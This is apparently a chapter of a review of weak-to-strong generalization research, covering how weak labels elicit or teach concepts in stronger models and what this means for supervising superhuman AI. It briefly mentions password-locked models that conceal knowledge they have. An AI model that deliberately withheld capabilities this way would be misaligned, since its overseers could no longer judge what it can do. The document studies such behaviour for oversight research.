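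Canavan and colleagues tested cases in which the prompt did ask for the right concept but the data contained a tempting rival. They built on Farquhar and colleagues' work, using more realistic datasets and a wider range of methods. In the first set of experiments, Llama 3.1 8B saw a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and had to identify the correct one. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and gave it a distracting feature:

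| Added feature | How it appeared | Effect on most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reported that a professor had given the same answer | Accuracy fell by over 10 points |
| Punctuation | The solution had extra or altered punctuation, such as exclamation marks | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |

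The other datasets each have two competing sets of labels. LIAR contains political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels. When it asked about correctness, almost every method's answers still matched the leaning labels better. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the prompt asked about explicitness, the answers from all but one method matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which uses the model's earlier answers as examples for later ones.

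Using a professor's opinion as the competing concept is slightly unfair, because an expert's opinion is usually evidence about the right answer. A model that gives it some weight has not necessarily confused truth with agreement. The same applies to Alice's opinion when the prompt calls her an expert, but not to Banana and Shed. LIAR has a different problem, since a model with eight billion parameters may not know whether many of the political claims are true. Making truth more salient would not supply the missing facts, although the model still shouldn't answer a factual question according to political leaning.

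Canavan and colleagues infer from the results that sycophancy is more salient than punctuation or tense, and that leaning is more salient than correctness. These are reasonable hypotheses, but because they were inferred from the results, they can't independently explain them. To test the hypotheses, researchers could first measure the salience of each concept, for instance by counting the labels a probe needs to learn it, and then predict which of two concepts the methods will find when both are present.

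Natural datasets can contain salient features that compete with the target concept, even when nobody added them. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same research, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that unsupervised methods did poorly at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, even with equal numbers of each in the training data. They attribute this partly to features such as answer length.

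The researchers tried two remedies. The first was ensembling, which combines the scores of many probes in the hope that some of them track the right concept. Each ensemble contained 128 or 256 probes, which were either random or the main directions found by PCA. In one version, each new probe counted positively if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples and negatively otherwise. The second remedy was to add correct labels from a much easier task, with statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used these labels to train a probe alongside the CCS loss, or to decide how much weight to give each probe in an ensemble.

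Ensembles of PCA probes were the only methods that favoured correctness over political leaning on LIAR when the prompt asked for it, but they did not avoid the rival concept on Civil Comments. A probe trained on easy labels still followed political leaning on LIAR, with or without the CCS loss. Separating the activations into clusters and adjusting each one separately, as another research group had proposed, did not appreciably help with the professor's opinion.

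Canavan and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Weak labels could do better, because they contain evidence against any rival concept that is unrelated to the supervisor's answers. They would help less if the supervisor's answers tended to follow the same rival. Suppose a supervisor copies the professor 30% of the time and otherwise judges the solutions itself with 80% accuracy, while the professor is right half the time. Its labels fit the truth better than they fit the professor's opinion, matching the first 71% of the time and the second 65%. But if we set the weights by averaging, as in the example with review length, a probe would still follow the professor's opinion whenever the activation for that opinion was more than about 1.2 times as strong as the activation for the truth.

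## What the student takes from its supervisor

Weak labels contain some of the supervisor's knowledge and some of its mistakes, and a student can pick up both. The strongest evidence that students gain knowledge this way comes from Goel and colleagues, who paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion and trained every pair on 15 language tasks.

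The researchers split each task's 10,000 training examples at random into two halves, the first for the supervisor and the second for the student. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy | Compared with the initial student |
|---|---|---|
| Initial student (only a new output layer trained) | 75.1% | |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 points |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% | +7.4 points |
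| Ceiling model, trained on correct labels | 86.3% | +11.2 points |
| Ceiling model and supervisor combined | 89.2% | +14.1 points |

The last row gives the accuracy of a hypothetical model that is right whenever the ceiling model or the supervisor is right. On 2.9% of all questions, the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, so Goel and colleagues argue that the usual ceiling is too low. A student that matched the hypothetical model would have a PGR of 10.0/7.1, or about 1.4.

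### Four groups of questions

To find out where the student's correct answers came from, the researchers sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered them correctly. They had trained both of these models on the same half of the data, with the same correct answers.

| Who was right | Share of questions (approximate) | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
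|---|---|---|
| Both | 76% | 97.2% |
| Only the ceiling model | 10% | 71.9% |
| Only the supervisor | 3% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 11% | 12.2% |

The accuracies come from the paper, and the shares follow from the averages in the first table. The shares are approximate because the paper averages accuracy over tasks whose groups differ in size. Combining the two columns gives the student an overall accuracy of about 84%, slightly above the reported 82.5%.

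Goel and colleagues attribute the 71.9% to elicitation, because the supervisor got those questions wrong and could not have supplied the answers. They attribute the 42.2% to complementary knowledge, because the strong model still got those questions wrong after training on correct labels.

The second effect looks modest because it involves a smaller group of questions. The student's correct answers in the 10% group add about 7.2 points to its overall accuracy, while those in the 3% group add about 1.2. The 3% group also can't put the student ahead of its supervisor, because the supervisor already answers all of those questions correctly. Complementary knowledge only reduces the student's loss there from 2.9 points to about 1.7, but that reduction still matters because the student's whole lead over the supervisor is 3.3 points.

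The 71.9% may not all be elicitation either. A student could learn a general rule from labels that are mostly right, then apply it correctly to a question its supervisor got wrong, as the reader of the textbook full of typos does.

### Whether a second run would do as well

The strong model may have known the answers that the ceiling model got wrong. The password-locked models showed that training can leave some of a model's knowledge unexpressed, and a second run might bring out answers that the first one missed. Some of the 42.2% could therefore be unrelated to the supervisor.

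Goel and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the questions that both models missed. The student got about 12% of those right, and they attribute much of this to chance, because fine-tuning on a different random half of the data changes about 11% of predictions. If chance alone produces 12%, then 42% is a large effect.

But 12% is probably too low a baseline, because when neither model was right, imitating the supervisor at all would have pushed the student towards the wrong answer. A second run on correct labels would avoid this problem. Questions that a small model can answer are also likely to be easier than questions that both models miss.

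The 11% figure can be used to estimate roughly how many errors a second run would correct. Suppose it applies to all of the ceiling model's test predictions, which the paper does not state, and that accuracy is 86.3% in both runs. Then half of the changes, or 5.5% of all questions, must be from wrong to right. The first run got 13.7% wrong, so the second would correct about 40% of those errors without any weak supervisor. That is almost the same as the 42.2% that Goel and colleagues attribute to the supervisor's knowledge.

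This estimate covers all of the ceiling model's errors. The rate could be higher or lower on the questions that only the supervisor got right, but the paper does not report that rate. Measuring it would require training a second ceiling model on the other half of the data and scoring it on those questions alone. Without this control, the 42.2% is weak evidence that students learn from their supervisors.

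### Other signs of transfer

The supervisor seems to have influenced the student's answers. Every question has two possible answers, so when the supervisor and the ceiling model disagree, the student must agree with one of them. In these cases, the student gave the supervisor's answer on average 42% of the time when the supervisor was right and 28% when it was wrong.

Students gave the supervisor's answer more often when the supervisor was phi-2, a small Microsoft model. They gave phi-2's answer 46% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong, compared with 41% and 27% for the other supervisors. In both cases, all three students followed phi-2 more than any other supervisor. Random differences between training runs would not easily produce such a consistent pattern, but each supervisor was right and wrong on a different set of questions, which may explain some of the gap.

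On the questions it had trained on, by contrast, the student gave the correct answer 59% of the time where only the supervisor was right and 56% of the time where only the ceiling model was right. It had therefore fitted many of the supervisor's labels, right and wrong, but matched them less often on new questions. Much of what it learned from the supervisor may have been answers to particular questions, which don't help with others.

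The researchers also tried three weaker supervisors but dropped them from the analysis because, on some tasks, their labels made the student less accurate. In those cases, the student had started out more accurate than its supervisor. If the labels only pointed to a concept the student already had, they should not have made it worse, so the dropped runs are further evidence that supervisors influence their students. Dropping these supervisors also means that the reported averages describe supervisors chosen partly because their students improved.

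Even when transfer is real, it doesn't have to come from the supervisor's pretraining. Goel and colleagues point out that the supervisor can also pass on what it learned from the correct answers in the first half of the data. The ceiling model was trained on the same answers, but two models can learn different things from them. Whether the knowledge comes from pretraining or from those answers, the student gains something it did not have, which counts as learning.

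*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows mathematically how transfer and prior knowledge can work together. In one setting, the student learns easy, task-specific features from its teacher and uses its own broader pretraining for hard features that the teacher can't capture. In another, the teacher was trained with too little regularization (a penalty that stops a model from fitting noise), and the student can correct for this and outperform it by using a suitable penalty of its own.

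### Different errors, larger gains

If students learn things that their supervisors know and the students don't, they should gain more from supervisors whose mistakes differ from their own. To test this, Goel and colleagues needed to measure how similar two models' errors are. Counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Two models that are each right on 90% of questions, with unrelated errors, are both right or both wrong on 82% of them.

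The measure therefore compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models' errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means the models agree completely. In the table of four groups, the supervisor and the ceiling model are both right or both wrong on about 87% of questions. Unrelated errors would give 71%, so their similarity is roughly (0.87 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.55. The full version, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. On yes-or-no questions, there is only one wrong answer, and the probabilities added little.

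Goel and colleagues measured the similarity between each supervisor and its student before weak training, then compared it with how much the student improved. The correlation was −0.85, so students improved most on tasks where their errors differed most from the supervisor's.

Part of this correlation arises because a student that starts out guessing has near-zero similarity to any supervisor and also has the most room to improve. When the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, the correlation shrank to −0.35. Based on the squared correlations, similarity accounts for about 72% of the variation before this adjustment and 12% of the remaining variation after it.

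The paper reports the smaller correlation as statistically significant (p < 0.01). But it also notes that similarity varies little between pairs of models on the same task. The 180 training runs may therefore be closer to 15 independent observations, and a correlation of −0.35 could easily arise by chance in a sample that small.

The measure also can't distinguish complementary knowledge from knowledge the student has but doesn't express, because it uses only the models' outputs. A student might differ from its supervisor because nothing has elicited its ability yet. The researchers added the comparison with a ceiling model for this reason. They also say that establishing cause would require a way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

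If complementary knowledge does matter, there may be less of it in future. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They compared 130 models on two collections of difficult multiple-choice questions, sorting the models into five bands by accuracy and measuring each model's similarity to models from other developers in the same band. The difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend, which was steeper for models tuned to follow instructions. For example, the similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the base models and 0.17 for the tuned versions.

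Models that share more of their mistakes can learn less from each other. However, the comparison behind this finding used models of similar ability, while weak-to-strong training pairs models of different ability. It doesn't measure how much knowledge a weak supervisor has that a much stronger student lacks.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student that follows its supervisor more closely picks up more of the supervisor's mistakes as well as more of its knowledge. Burns and colleagues measured how closely the student followed by counting how often it gave the supervisor's answer on test questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, the two often agreed at a noticeably higher rate than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions.

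When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had finished one pass through the data. These students must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes, because they had seen each example at most once and overfitting usually means memorizing examples seen repeatedly. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the ground-truth labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked.

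Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to imitate. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting other models' errors, at least with limited data. The finding fits the elicitation hypothesis, since the right concept should be easier for a larger student to reach, but it is not evidence independent of the students' accuracy. If the supervisor gets a yes-or-no question wrong, a student that doesn't copy the mistake must be right, so copying fewer mistakes is the same as being more accurate on those questions, whatever the reason.

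The type of mistake also matters. The researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but with errors on different questions, such as random ones, the longest ones or those where the ceiling model's confidence was lowest. PGR varied widely between the sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random, but they picked up the mistakes much faster when the errors were on the longest questions.

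In the most extreme version, the researchers made the supervisor trivial to imitate by ending every prompt with its opinion, for example "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. The student had the same pretraining and presumably still knew as much about the task. So weak labels can elicit a concept the student already has only if the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy.

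### Rewarding the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues tried to reduce copying with the confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. In place of the weak label, the target for each question becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's current answer

The weak label is a probability, while the student's answer is rounded to 1 for yes or 0 for no. Because the tasks are balanced, the researchers set the cut-off so that half of each batch counts as yes. The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

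Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's current answer is "yes". With α = 0, the target is 0.3, which pushes the student towards "no". With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which pushes the student towards a confident "yes". Even if the supervisor gave "yes" a probability of 0, the target would be 0.75.

Once α passes 0.5, no single weak label can flip the student's answer to the question it labels. For the largest students, this happens about 13% of the way through training. The weak labels therefore influence the student mainly before then, when they can indicate which concept people want. After that, training mostly reinforces the answers the student already gives.

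The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It also reduced copying. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the truth more often than they matched the supervisor's answers, although it had trained on the supervisor's labels. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, the confidence loss also reduced the benefit of stopping training at the ideal moment from 15 points of PGR to about 5.

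Rewarding confidence helps only if the student is already more accurate than its supervisor. The loss reinforces a confident mistake just as strongly as a correct answer. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose they disagree on 200 of 1,000 questions. If the student is right on 140 of those, keeping its answers instead of the supervisor's gives 80 more correct answers. If it is right on only 60, keeping its answers gives 80 fewer.

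The initial students in the experiments by Goel and colleagues did not meet this condition because they started out less accurate than their supervisors. The slow rise in α gives weak labels time to improve the student first, but does not guarantee that they will. Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. It also helped little or did harm on some datasets, including ones where larger models did worse even with correct labels. When the researchers made the supervisor trivial to imitate, PGR with the confidence loss averaged 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks.

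The method can also discard complementary knowledge. When the supervisor and the ceiling model disagreed, the ceiling model was right about 78% of the time, so a student with the same knowledge as the ceiling model would usually be right to trust its own answer. But it would then miss the questions that only the supervisor could answer. Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss throughout, which may have limited how much their students learned from their supervisors. Ordinary fine-tuning might have passed on more of both the supervisors' knowledge and their mistakes.

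### Later tests of the confidence loss

Tests on smaller models have found much smaller benefits. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss beat ordinary fine-tuning on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 and 0.079 on two different tests). The group notes that the original results also showed little effect for models of about this size, so its experiment doesn't contradict the large gains with GPT-4.

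In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model supervised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension dataset. The confidence loss raised the student's accuracy from 68.7% to 70.4% and its PGR from 0.22 to 0.30. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement with GPT-2 models. In that experiment, α was only 0.2 because small batches made the confidence term unstable.

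The confidence loss is still a standard baseline. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares against it, and treats the strong ceiling as the upper limit for a student trained only on weak labels. If Goel and colleagues are right, a student that made full use of its supervisor's knowledge could exceed that limit.

The experiment with AI agents as researchers tests more directly whether the student's own answers must already be good. Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to checking mathematics and code. One method, which relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much weaker.

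Another of the agents' methods estimated how reliable each weak label was, then combined the label with the strong model's own preference, giving the preference more weight when the label seemed unreliable. This method reached a PGR of 0.78 on the original chat data but brought no clear improvement (half a percentage point) with Claude Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the base model's preferences being too weak to correct the labels. They had asked the model only to choose between A and B in a single token, and they suspect that letting it reason first might have brought out a stronger preference.

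## Tasks and skills missing from pretraining

The elicitation hypothesis predicts that weak labels won't lift a student above its supervisor on a task that pretraining didn't cover. To test this, we need to be clear about what "didn't cover" means. Suppose the task is to judge whether a Latin sentence is grammatical. The pretraining data might contain:

- Latin exercises with the mistakes marked. The student has seen people do the task, and the labels only need to indicate that this is the task people want.
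- Latin books but no marked exercises. The student has never seen the task, but it has probably learned features that track Latin grammar, because they help it predict the next word. The labels have to connect those features to an answer.
- No Latin at all. The labels have to supply the grammar too.

A student may have seen a task in pretraining, not seen it but learned the features it needs, or learned neither the task nor those features. The boundaries are loose, since a student pretrained on Italian but not Latin has some features that partly fit Latin. Still, testing whether weak labels can teach a skill requires a student that lacks the features.

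### Pretraining leakage

Many of the language tasks used by Burns and colleagues may have appeared in the models' pretraining data, a problem known as pretraining leakage. For example, they think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contain simple science questions like those in SciQ, perhaps from online forums or with slightly different wording. A model trained on many science questions followed by correct answers should easily pick out the concept of a correct answer. Future models may have important abilities that were never demonstrated in their pretraining text, and these could be harder to elicit, in which case the results on language tasks would be too optimistic.

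Leakage doesn't necessarily raise PGR, because the supervisor and the ceiling model can benefit from it too. In the earlier example with scores of 60%, 75% and 80%, PGR stays at 0.75 if leakage adds five points to each score. But if it adds three points only to the student's score, because poor labels elicit answers to familiar questions more easily, PGR rises to 0.90. The worry is therefore that leakage makes weak labels unusually effective compared with correct ones.

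### Image classes without class labels

Burns and colleagues ran one experiment that avoids this kind of leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two stronger networks pretrained with DINO. DINO trains a network to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image, without using any class labels. The students also can't take text prompts, so the researchers could not get answers by prompting them.

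The images came from ImageNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. AlexNet labelled 40,000 of them, and the researchers trained linear probes on the frozen students to predict its labels. They tested the probes on another 10,000 images:

| Student | AlexNet | Probe on AlexNet's labels | Probe on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

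ViT-B/8 gained more over AlexNet than ResNet-50 did, but it has a lower PGR because its ceiling is 11 points higher.

This shows that a student can outperform its supervisor even when its pretraining included no examples of the task being done, but not that weak labels can teach a missing skill. The students were frozen, so the features that separate one class from another must have come from pretraining. DINO's training encourages such features because two crops of a photograph of a beagle have the beagle in common.

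The labels still had to supply the class divisions, because nothing in the pictures determines that ImageNet should have separate classes for different dog breeds, or where one class should end and another begin. The probes learned all 1,000 classes from AlexNet's labels, so under a strict definition some of this is learning.

The large number of classes may also have made AlexNet's errors less harmful. There were about 40 training images per class, and AlexNet would have labelled about 23 of them correctly on average. If the other 17 labels are spread over several wrong classes, the correct class is still clearly the most common. On a yes-or-no task, all the errors fall on the one wrong answer. The PGRs here are therefore hard to compare with those on the language tasks.

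### Chess puzzles

Chess falls between a seen task and an unseen one. The pretraining data of the GPT-4 models included chess games by players rated at least 1800, written as lists of moves. The puzzles use the same format, but the correct answer to a puzzle is the best move, while the games record whatever moves the players made. Burns and colleagues trained each supervisor on 50,000 puzzles, had it choose a move in another 50,000, and fine-tuned the students on those moves.

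PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For any given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, whereas it rose on the language tasks.

PGR can fall simply because the ceiling rises. If a supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and its student solves 30%, PGR is 0.40 when the ceiling is 45%, but 0.20 when the ceiling is 70%. With the smallest supervisors, student accuracy stayed roughly flat as student size increased. Flat accuracy is still a poor result, because the larger students had more ability to elicit.

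One possible explanation is that pretraining covered chess less well than language. But larger models solved more puzzles even without fine-tuning, and some students with much weaker supervisors ended up worse than the same model had been before fine-tuning. A lack of chess knowledge can't explain that decline, because those students already had a skill that training on the weak labels suppressed.

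The form of the task may matter more. On a yes-or-no question, a student that rejects its supervisor's wrong answer must be right, but in chess it can reject one bad move and choose another. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors on chess, as they did on the language tasks, but with the smallest supervisors this did not make them more accurate. The chess labels were also single moves without probabilities, so they gave the student no information about its supervisor's confidence.

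The supervisors' mistakes may also have been easy to learn, and the chess students had more opportunity to learn them than the students on the language tasks. The chess students made five passes through the data without early stopping. The language students made at most two passes and stopped early based on their agreement with the weak labels.

Bootstrapping through models of intermediate size improved PGR, especially for the larger students. The smallest model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on up to the largest student. With this method, accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks in early experiments, and none on chatbot preferences.

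The final student had the same pretraining as before, so its earlier failure was at least partly due to the labels. But the intermediate models had their own knowledge of chess, and the final student may have learned from them.

We can't tell from these results how much of the problem came from the form of the task, the supervisors' mistakes or the training schedule. It would help to test a yes-or-no version, asking whether a given move is the best one, on the same schedule as the language tasks. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included chess games.

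### When the gains appear during pretraining

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the task fixed and varied how much pretraining the student had. The students were 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models. They had to predict which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or, in a second dataset, more harmless. Each student trained for one pass on 4,000 examples labelled by a smaller model, such as the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia or OLMo.

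Weak-to-strong generalization essentially did not occur when the student was one of roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. These cover only about the first 3% of training (4,000 of 143,000 steps), because Pythia's checkpoints are concentrated near the start. Accuracy improved at later checkpoints and eventually levelled off, with some fluctuation. Yao and colleagues call this a phase transition, which suggests a sudden jump, but they also describe the improvement as progressive.

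They also trained linear probes on correct labels at each checkpoint. Over the first 50 checkpoints, students did better when the probes did better. The table gives *R*², the share of the variation in student accuracy that a straight-line relationship accounts for. For comparison, the last column uses the checkpoint's evaluation loss, a standard measure of progress in pretraining:

| Model and task | *R*² with probe accuracy | *R*² with evaluation loss |
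|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

In three of the four cases, probe accuracy better predicted whether weak training would work. Yao and colleagues infer that weak-to-strong generalization becomes possible once the relevant concepts are linear enough in the model's activations.

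The two measures may be nearly the same, though. The paper describes each student as a linear output layer on a frozen model, but it also refers to fine-tuning the students. If the model was frozen, each student was a linear probe trained on weak labels. The correlation would then mean only that a probe trained on weak labels works well where a probe trained on correct labels does.

With the model frozen, the student would also almost certainly fail at the earliest checkpoints, because it could not build any features it lacked. The experiment would show that useful features appear early in pretraining, but not that weak labels cannot create them. Fine-tuning the whole network would be a fairer test, although 4,000 preference labels contain far too little information to teach a network to read English. If students trained on correct labels also fell short of the supervisor at these checkpoints,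 errors in the weak labels would not be the main obstacle.

Yao and colleagues support their claim with a mathematical model in which the student, the supervisor and the truth are each a direction in a space of *d* dimensions. Pretraining applies PCA to unlabelled data to give the student a starting direction. Without pretraining, the student starts at almost a right angle to the truth. They adapt an earlier proof to show that such a student makes almost no progress, even when trained on correct labels, if the number of labels grows only in proportion to *d*.

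A student that starts close enough to the truth stays close to it during weak training. The proof guarantees this only for a student that starts within about 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the function the network uses, but in simulations about 50 degrees seemed to be close enough. The theorem limits the student's error without directly comparing it with the supervisor's, so the student is certain to do better than the supervisor only if the supervisor's error is larger than that limit.

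In a simulation of long training runs, a student that started with an alignment of 0.1 (where 1 is a perfect match) never overtook its supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or above overtook it quickly, then slowly drifted back towards it as training continued.

The labels play a larger role in another simulation, where the student started further from the truth than its supervisor but, with a suitable learning rate, finished closer. Pretraining had not put this student ahead, so it needed the weak labels to overtake the supervisor. Goel and colleagues' students also started out less accurate than their supervisors.

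The proof that students fail without pretraining applies to deliberately difficult tasks, in which the correct answers have no linear or quadratic trend that a randomly initialized student could learn. On easier tasks, students can succeed without pretraining.

### Students with no pretraining

The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* starts with random weights and still becomes more accurate than its teacher. The task is to sort artificial images into two classes. Each image contains noise and two clues to its class, each of which is either easy or hard, much as a dog's face may be easier to recognize than its tail. In the main simulation, 40% of the images have two easy clues, 30% have one of each, and 30% have two hard clues.

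The teacher is a linear model, so it can't use hard clues. A hard clue can appear as a pattern or as its exact opposite, and both indicate the same class, but a linear model responds to them in opposite ways. The teacher therefore has to guess when an image has no easy clues, and it should be right on about 70 + 15 = 85% of images. The trained teacher scored 85.1%.

The student is a small nonlinear network that can use separate units for the two versions of a hard clue. It learns from images with both kinds of clue, which the teacher labels correctly because of the easy one. Out of every 100 images, 60 contain a hard clue, and about 45 of those have the right label. That is enough for the student to learn what the hard clue means and then classify images on which the teacher only guesses. At its best, with 20,000 weak labels, it classified nearly all new images correctly.

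Neither model had the features at the start, and the teacher could never represent the solution. The weak labels still contained enough information for the student to find it. This is a clear case of learning, and it shows that a student can outperform its supervisor by acquiring new knowledge, not only by drawing on what it already knows.

The effect was smaller on real images. The researchers used MNIST handwritten digits and made the digits 4 to 9 the hard clues by dimming them to 2% of their original brightness. Each input showed two digits, both even or both odd, surrounded by noise, and the task was to say which. With 1,000 weak labels, the student averaged 88.3% and its teacher 85.9%. With 500 labels the student did slightly worse than the teacher, and with 2,500 its lead was only 0.7 points, well within the variation between runs.

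*From Linear to Nonlinear* describes work by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) on student and teacher networks that differ in width. Both networks use random features, meaning that the first layer keeps its random starting weights and training adjusts only how to combine its outputs. Neither network can learn new features, and the student's features were not learned from earlier data. The student can still outperform its teacher if training stops early.

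A simplified calculation shows why stopping early can help. Suppose the student fits each pattern in its labels at its own rate λ, so that after time *t* it has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of that pattern. If the truth has a rate of 1 and the teacher's errors have a rate of 0.01, then at *t* = 5 the student has fitted 99% of the truth but only 5% of the errors. By *t* = 500, it has fitted 99% of the errors too.

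In both studies, the student's advantage comes from something other than knowledge. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* has a more suitable structure than its teacher, and the data include enough images that contain both easy and hard clues. Medvedev and colleagues' student has a wider network and stops training before it fits its teacher's errors. These advantages only help if the task suits them. For example, if hard clues never appeared with easy ones, the labels would contain no information about what the hard clues mean.

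Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is "fundamentally necessary" for weak-to-strong generalization. They limit this claim to large language models, and accept in an appendix that students in some theoretical settings manage without pretraining. The claim is plausible, because nobody would expect a language model with random weights to learn a language task from a few thousand yes-or-no labels. But even if students need pretraining, not all of their gains necessarily come from it.

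A pretrained student could also learn from clues that occur together. Suppose a supervisor recognizes bad arguments only by their rude tone. Its student can also represent logical structure, but has never used it for this task. If rude arguments in the training data are often illogical, the student can learn that logic matters from the correctly labelled examples, and then recognize polite bad arguments that the supervisor misses.

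### Withholding a skill on purpose

None of these experiments removes a particular skill from a language model's pretraining and then trains the model on weak labels. The DINO students already had useful features, the chess students were pretrained on chess games, and the randomly initialized networks lacked general knowledge as well as the skill. Burns and colleagues called for more systematic work on pretraining leakage.

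Researchers have already used parts of the necessary design. Deeb and Roger invented birthdays that no model could have known, and *Bits That Count* varied whether a model had learned multiplication before fine-tuning. An invented language would allow a similar test with weak labels:

1. Make up a language whose grammar is unlike that of any real language, and write a program that generates sentences and marks the mistakes.
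2. Pretrain three copies of a network on the same ordinary text, with one difference. One copy also reads sentences with the mistakes marked, another reads correct sentences with no marks, and the last reads more ordinary text instead.
3. Train a small model on correct labels until it can judge about 70% of new sentences correctly, then have it label a fresh set.
4. Fine-tune each copy of the larger network on those weak labels. Fine-tune fresh copies on correct labels to measure a separate ceiling for each kind of pretraining.

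The elicitation hypothesis predicts that the copies that have read the language can beat the supervisor, but that the copy that hasn't will stay at or below the supervisor's 70%. Suppose the copy that read unmarked sentences reaches 85% and the copy that read none reaches 74%. The copy that read none would then have learned enough from the labels to beat its supervisor by four points, and reading the language beforehand would have added another 11 points.

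We couldn't simply conclude that 4 of the 15 points gained by the better-prepared copy came from learning, because that copy already has the features and may not need to learn what the other copy did. The experiment would still show how much a student that lacks the skill can improve from weak labels.

The test should also include labels with random mistakes at the same rate as the supervisor's. A student with no knowledge of the language might average out random mistakes but imitate the supervisor's real ones, so testing with random mistakes alone would make learning look easier than it is. Training on different numbers of labels would show whether the unprepared copy can't catch up or just needs more labels. Raw accuracy would be easier to compare than PGR, because each copy has its own ceiling.

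Removing a real skill, such as chess, would be more realistic but harder to do precisely. Deleting every game record would still leave books and articles that discuss good moves, while a broader filter might also remove text useful for learning planning or logic. An invented language avoids this problem, but its rules may be so simple that any capable network can learn them from a few labels, or so unusual that the results are weak evidence about the skills people care about.

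The ceiling matters most when a student fails. If the copy pretrained without the language scores 70% with weak labels and 90% with correct ones, it was able to learn the skill, but not from this supervisor's labels. If it scores 70% with both, the task may be too hard to learn from that many examples, even with correct labels.

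## What elicitation would mean for supervising superhuman models

All of these experiments used tasks with known answers. Extending their results to models whose work nobody can check, as Burns and colleagues hope to do, takes four premises:

1. The gains in today's experiments come mostly from elicitation.
2. A superhuman model will already represent the concept people want, such as whether code does what the user asked or whether an answer is true.
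3. That concept will be more salient in the model than its rivals.
4. Human labels, despite their errors, will be enough to pick it out.

The argument works only if all four are true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

### What an automated search found

The results from prompting and self-labelling support the premise that today's gains come mostly from elicitation, at least for tasks that human text covers well. The main objection is that students may also pick up knowledge from their supervisors, as Goel and colleagues argue. One reply is that if elicitation accounts for most of the gains, the best training methods should rely heavily on what the student already knows.

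Wen and colleagues' experiment with AI agents offers some evidence on this. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a vague starting direction each, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and otherwise let them choose their own methods. The agents shared their findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. The researchers describe five of the resulting methods in detail:

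| Method | PGR | What it uses from the student | What it does with the weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolutionary search | 0.93 | A direction in the activations, found without labels | Trusts labels more where they agree with that direction |
| Noise model | 0.78 | Its preferences under several prompts | Estimates how reliable each label is and corrects it |
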